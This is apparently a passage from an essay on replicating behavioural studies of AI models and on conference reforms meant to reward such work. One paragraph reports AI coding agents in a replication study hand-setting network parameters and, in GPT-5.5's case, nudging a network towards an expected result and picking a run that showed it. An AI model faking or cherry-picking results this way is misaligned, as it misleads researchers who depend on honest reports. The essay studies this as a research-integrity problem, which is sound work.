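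Kelly, Mondorf and Beger's teams all followed up earlier doubts about models' abilities and presented their work as a new benchmark or dataset. Presenting a follow-up study this way may help it get past reviewers who dislike incremental work, but new questions are also the best protection against models having already seen the old ones, so the presentation alone is weak evidence of the researchers' motives.

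### Slow replication and fast models

The obvious reply to Mitchell is that AI research can't move as slowly as psychology, because its subjects change faster. Human infants didn't change between 2007 and 2024. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in July 2026 and their paper appeared in November, yet 16 of the 18 models it ranked came out between those dates.

The fast release of new models is a good reason not to repeat a study once, slowly, on the original model, but a weaker reason not to write a test that other people can rerun. After critics of the GPT-3 study thought of scrambling the alphabet, later researchers could test five newer models without recruiting anyone. Fast releases also make replication more valuable in one way, because a false claim about one model can shape what people expect of its successors.

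AI agents may also make replication much cheaper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, they hid a figure showing a paper's results and gave an agent one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it, on a smaller scale if necessary. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a larger coding agent, and another AI system graded the work. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the machine learning tasks, all of which it had trained on, and on 60 percent of the science tasks, which were new to it.

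Some of the differences were about honesty as much as skill. One figure showed what a trained network could do. When the training failed in an early attempt, Faraday's coding agent started to set the network's parameters by hand, but Faraday stopped it and got the training to work. On the same task, GPT-5.5 nudged the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a version that happened to show it.

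These agents aren't ready to check behavioural research unaided. All of them did worse on newer papers, and some did worst on papers about language, a category that includes most behavioural studies of current models. The grading is also uncertain. Two experts ranking the same attempts agreed on about 65 percent of pairs, while the automatic grader and an expert agreed on about 60 percent. The researchers had picked cases that their grader and a simpler one ranked differently, so agreement on ordinary cases may be higher.

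A more serious problem is that the grader rewards agreement with the original paper. Two of its five criteria are how well the replication supports the paper's claim and how closely the new figure resembles the original. An agent that did the replication properly and found the claim false could lose marks on both. Mitchell describes much the same bias against negative results in human reviewers, and training with this grader would teach it to the agent.

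An exact copy of an experiment repeats its flaws. An agent that reproduced the 1904 inquiry would have confirmed that Hans could do arithmetic. Pfungst exposed the flaw by changing the experiment so that the questioner's face was hidden. Falck and colleagues took a step towards testing such changes with 20 tasks that altered either the data or the claim, and their grader rated Faraday's work higher than GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. But Claude Opus 4.8 had generated the alterations, and nobody had checked whether the grader could judge such tasks.

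## Changes to review rules, awards and venues

Making replication easier won't change what researchers study if replications still count for little in hiring. Since 2018, conferences and journals have tried to give more credit for work without a new method, mostly by rewriting their instructions to reviewers or adding paper categories. In 2026, several also limited how many papers a person can submit. There is very little evidence on whether any of this has changed which questions researchers choose.

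### Instructions to reviewers

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers not to require that a paper beat earlier results. The Association for Computational Linguistics' guidelines for its shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, describe state-of-the-art results as neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution. ICML told its 2026 reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method, and that insight gained by evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". NeurIPS used almost the same words.

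Such instructions address much of what Sculley and colleagues complained about, but ICML still emphasises novelty and impact elsewhere. Its call for position papers says that the main track emphasises "original research and novel results". ICML reviewers can recommend a clear acceptance only if they expect a paper to have a high impact on at least one area of AI or a moderate impact on several. ICML also lists papers with "well-known results" among its examples of work that deserves the lowest score, and a reviewer could give that score to a careful replication of a famous finding.

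Karl and colleagues point out that reviewers came to rely on performance even though conferences had long asked them to consider significance and relevance. New guidelines may therefore not change that habit.

From 2026, ICML publishes the reviews, the authors' replies and the original submission for every accepted paper, and for rejected papers whose authors opt in. Somebody could use these records to count how often reviewers of behavioural studies ask for a new method or a better score. Authors who feel badly treated may be more likely to opt in, so ICLR, which makes its reviews public whatever the decision, would provide a fairer sample.

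*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that began publishing in 2022, does not consider novelty when deciding whether to accept a paper. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A replication can meet both criteria. The journal also has no annual deadline, which suits studies whose duration is hard to predict.

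Authors may still prefer NeurIPS on their CVs. At the 2019 workshop that Sodhani and colleagues describe, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that researchers submit to journals and that conferences then choose journal papers to publicise. NeurIPS (2026) does this on a small scale. Its Journal Track has 88 papers this year, about one for every 90 in the main track, and 64 of the 88 are from TMLR.

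Authors fill in reproducibility checklists to state whether they have reported details such as their settings, number of runs and code. There is better evidence that these checklists have an effect than there is for most reforms. Epstein and colleagues cite a finding that only 6 percent of 400 authors at two leading AI conferences shared their new algorithm's code. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50 percent to nearly 75 percent in a year. The conference had also started to encourage authors to submit code, so the rise can't be attributed to the checklist alone. Shared code makes it easier to study somebody else's system, but it doesn't increase the reward for doing that work.

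### Judging papers by the behaviour they predict

Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a bigger change, in which reviewers would judge an idea by its "signatures", the patterns it predicts in the behaviour of modern models. They would check that the idea is specific enough to be wrong, that it implies the signature, and that the experiment could detect it. They would no longer reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score or a general theorem.

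The proposal includes a hypothetical study of "topic inertia". A simplified analysis of attention in Transformers suggests that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. To test this, a researcher takes extracts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents, which the models can't have memorised. The researcher has several models continue each extract and measures how similar in meaning the continuation is to the prompt. If similarity doesn't rise with prompt length, the hypothesis is wrong. The control is an older type of network without attention, which should show no rise.

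Diaz-Rodriguez expects current reviewers to object to the short prompts and to old models such as Llama 2, and thinks such objections are a barrier to researchers with little computing power. But readers who use current models have good reason to ask about those models, and testing a newer open-weight model on short prompts would take little computing power. The simple older network is also a weak control, because it differs from Llama 2 in much more than attention.

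Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges the more general objection that researchers can unconsciously adjust a small, specially designed experiment until it confirms their idea. Shared benchmarks are harder to adjust in this way. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and negative controls can make such experiments at least as rigorous as benchmarks, and tells reviewers not to accept patterns that authors found first and explained afterwards. But reviewers usually can't tell from a finished paper whether the pattern or the explanation came first.

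Karl and colleagues suggest that authors first submit their idea and experimental design without any results. Reviewers would make an initial decision, and the authors would then add the results for a second check. This would protect sound studies with dull results, but it would do less for accidental discoveries such as emergent misalignment.

### New categories of paper

Nakkiran and Belkin complained in 2022 that behavioural experiments had no subject area of their own, and that is still largely true. NeurIPS listed 21 topics in its 2026 call, and the behaviour of trained models wasn't among them, although NeurIPS encourages analysis of existing methods in a sentence below the list. ICML listed ten topics and didn't name behavioural studies either, but it did include evaluation, with "meta studies, replicability and validity" among the examples. ICLR invited work from all areas of machine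 learning. Behavioural studies are therefore eligible at all three conferences. Biecek and colleagues want conferences to add "model analysis" as an explicit category, with its own guidance for reviewers.

NeurIPS (2026) introduced five "contribution types" for its main track: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but apply its criteria differently. The organisers' examples of negative results include the experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned random labels.

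NeurIPS tells reviewers that a paper reporting a negative result doesn't have to propose a remedy. This should reduce the temptation to attach a small fix to a finding. But the result must matter to many people, rest on deeper analysis and contradict "a popularly held understanding". Suppose a researcher finds that the newest chatbot still gives worse medical advice when a question contains spelling mistakes. Patients and doctors would want to know, but the result is hardly surprising, so the paper would have to go in as a General submission.

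The new types could eventually help test whether rewards change what people study, which earlier evidence doesn't do, because ICML's 2026 call had no equivalent. If the Negative Results type has this effect, such papers should increase faster at NeurIPS than at ICML. The 2027 submissions will be more informative than the 2026 ones, which won't be much use because NeurIPS announced the types on April 16, only 20 days before the full-paper deadline, when authors could do little more than choose a label for work they had nearly finished.

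NeurIPS also has a track for tests and data, which opened in 2021 as Datasets and Benchmarks and this year became Evaluations & Datasets. NeurIPS says that submissions "need not introduce a new model or outperform prior work", and lists audits, red teaming, negative results and reproductions of earlier evaluations among the subjects it welcomes. This is probably the closest that the three main conferences come to having a track for behavioural research.

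The renamed track still doesn't suit every study of model behavior. In explaining the new name, its chairs wrote that a submission's main contribution should be a better understanding of evaluation practices. A paper showing that a popular benchmark fails to detect flattery clearly qualifies, but a paper about when a chatbot flatters its users may not if it has no lesson about testing. Its authors have to guess which track's reviewers will treat it better, because NeurIPS doesn't let them switch after submission.

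The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), first held in 2024, avoids some of this difficulty by specialising in one kind of model. Its organisers list the science of language models as a topic, alongside evaluation and safety, so a study of how such a model behaves is obviously relevant there. However, COLM is still young, and publishing there brings less prestige than publishing at NeurIPS.

Position-paper tracks have less to offer behavioural researchers. ICML judges position papers on whether they make a compelling case, even if the reviewer disagrees. Karl and colleagues published their criticisms as an ICML position paper, as did Diaz-Rodriguez. Researchers can use the track to argue that the field should study existing models, but ICML sends technical research without a position, including studies of those models, back to the main track.

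### Negative results, refutations and prestige

Venues for negative results have had mixed success. Karl and colleagues found that an online journal for interesting negative results in language processing and machine learning had shown little recent activity, and that a special issue of *SIGKDD Explorations* on unexpected results had no successor. Workshops were doing better. One, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", focused its 2023 meeting on the failures of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many purposes. Another covered negative results in language research. Karl and colleagues argue that an annual workshop is not enough for a field this large and that every speciality should have an outlet.

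Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences have no reliable way to correct mistakes in papers they have accepted. They propose a track for work that challenges earlier findings, which reviewers would judge by standards suited to that purpose. As a sample submission, they offered a critique of a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025.

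Such a track would reward people for checking claims, including claims about behaviour. It could also encourage them to look for famous papers to attack, since overturning one would attract more attention than confirming it. The track would need to publish successful replications too. It would also need to publish replies from the original researchers, as the long dispute over the helpful triangle shows.

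Separate tracks may carry less prestige. According to Sodhani and colleagues, participants in the 2019 workshop worried that recurring workshops with their own proceedings could create an "unhealthy two-tier system". NeurIPS tries to prevent this by publishing Evaluations & Datasets papers in the same proceedings as main-track papers and aiming to review them just as strictly, but hiring committees can still give them less weight.

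Suppose a behavioural study has a 24 percent chance of acceptance in the main track and a 36 percent chance in a separate one, but a committee gives a separate-track paper only half the credit of a main-track paper. Submitting to the separate track then lowers the author's expected credit from 0.24 to 0.18 of a main-track paper. At these acceptance rates, the separate track helps the author only if its papers get more than two thirds of main-track credit. A separate track also gives main-track reviewers an excuse to send behavioural studies elsewhere.

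The alternative is to keep all papers together and hope that reviewers apply suitable standards. Workshop participants feared that papers analysing earlier research would be overlooked if reviewers judged them by the usual criteria. They suggested a small track for such papers, modelled on one at a computer security conference that accepts critical syntheses without new results. Every accepted paper would get a talk, which would help offset any loss of prestige.

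### Awards

Some reformers would also change the prizes. Besides the award that Nakkiran and Belkin proposed, people at the 2019 workshop suggested prizes for the best comparison of results and the "best discussion of limitations". The second would reward authors for admitting limitations that most of them now have a reason to hide.

Behavioural research can already win ordinary prizes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023 for *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that apparent leaps in language models' abilities often come from the choice of scoring rule. Jiang, Chai and colleagues won a best paper award in 2025 for *Artificial Hivemind*, which found that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Senior researchers on the award committees evidently respect such work. But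 these papers had already got past the reviewers, and there are so few prizes that they hardly change an author's expected reward.

### TuringBox and shared catalogues

Epstein and colleagues thought access was as much of a problem as credit. In 2018 they proposed TuringBox, an online marketplace with two kinds of user. "Contributors" would upload algorithms, or software that connected to commercial systems. "Examiners", including social scientists who couldn't install such systems themselves, would design tests for them. Each "box" would combine a set of inputs, the systems under study and a way to measure their outputs. The name alludes to the enclosures that animal behaviourists of the 1930s used for controlled experiments.

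Contributors would gain a reputation, a convenient way to compare their systems with others, and new measures of properties such as fairness, while examiners would get systems to study. No money would change hands. Companies might upload a product to show that it was unbiased. Epstein and colleagues hoped for an effect like that of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which had let psychologists run large experiments cheaply online.

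The team demonstrated TuringBox at a conference in 2018, with two interactive case studies of algorithmic auditing, but the marketplace apparently never opened to the public. The project's website is still labelled "not yet a functional site", with the full version "coming soon". MIT Media Lab's *TuringBox* page lists Epstein, Payne, Rahwan and Cebrian as past members.

The team doesn't explain why, but contributors would have gained little reputation until many examiners had joined, and examiners had no reason to join until there were interesting systems to examine. A company that suspected its product was biased would also have been unlikely to volunteer it.

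Much of what contributors were supposed to provide became available anyway, for commercial reasons. Hugging Face now hosts over a million models, and developers sell access to their best systems by the query. This has made behavioural studies far easier, but the researchers who do them still need credit for their work.

In 2026, Biecek and colleagues proposed catalogues to organise what researchers find. One would record how models descend from each other, so that users of a fine-tuned model could see the known faults in its parent. Another would hold the findings, with links to the code and data needed to check them. Biecek and colleagues suggest that a non-profit consortium independent of any one laboratory should run it, with a procedure for withholding dangerous vulnerabilities until developers can respond. Their precedent is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques that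 has become a standard reference in cybersecurity.

They warn that such a catalogue loses value quickly unless somebody maintains it, and ask funders to commit for many years. Few people build a career on maintenance, and the same is true of replication. A catalogue would probably attract more contributors if each entry had a named author and other researchers could cite it. Even then, entries would help contributors' careers only if hiring committees treated them as research.

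### Limits on the number of papers

In 2026 several organisations tried directly to reduce the number of papers submitted. On October 1, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In October, the limit's first month, they rose to 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy.

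STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for 2027. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had reached 1,665 by November.

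Neither limit affects someone who writes one or two papers a year, which may be why the totals kept rising, though they might have risen faster without the limits. The videos are more relevant to the dispute over research culture, because authors are asked in them to show that they understand their results. But an author can understand a new method without knowing much about how the trained model behaves.

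Limiting submissions wouldn't necessarily lead to more behavioural papers. A group with more finished papers than it may submit will choose those most likely to be accepted, and if reviewers prefer new methods, it will drop the behavioural studies first. But a limit also makes each submission more valuable than the time it took, which helps slow projects. The table applies such a limit to the student's three projects from the earlier example, with the same invented figures.

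| Project | Expected accepted papers per submission | Expected citations per submission |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| Behavioural study | 0.24 | 9.6 |
| Behavioural study with a fix | 0.36 | 14.4 |

The method paper earned more citations per year than the plain behavioural study, but it earns slightly fewer per submission. An author who has reached the submission limit and wants citations should therefore submit the study, while one who needs accepted papers should still submit the method. A study that includes a fix is a better choice than either. Limits could also help indirectly by giving reviewers time to read more carefully, but only if submissions fall.

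Some limits on submissions could discourage the outsiders whom Rahwan and colleagues wanted to attract. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one submission that has no author qualified to review for the conference, because much of the recent growth in submissions has come from such papers. A psychologist with three good studies of chatbots might have to find a machine learning researcher to co-author two of them. That could improve the papers, but it makes outsiders depend on machine learning researchers taking an interest in their work.

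A limit on what employers count would affect more people than a limit on submissions. Lance Fortnow's blog post *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes an appeal from theoretical computer scientists who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones. Committees would also test how well the candidate understood them. If machine learning departments did the same, a student would gain nothing from a fourth paper and could spend longer on the first three. Whether any of those was a behavioural study would still depend on what the committee valued.
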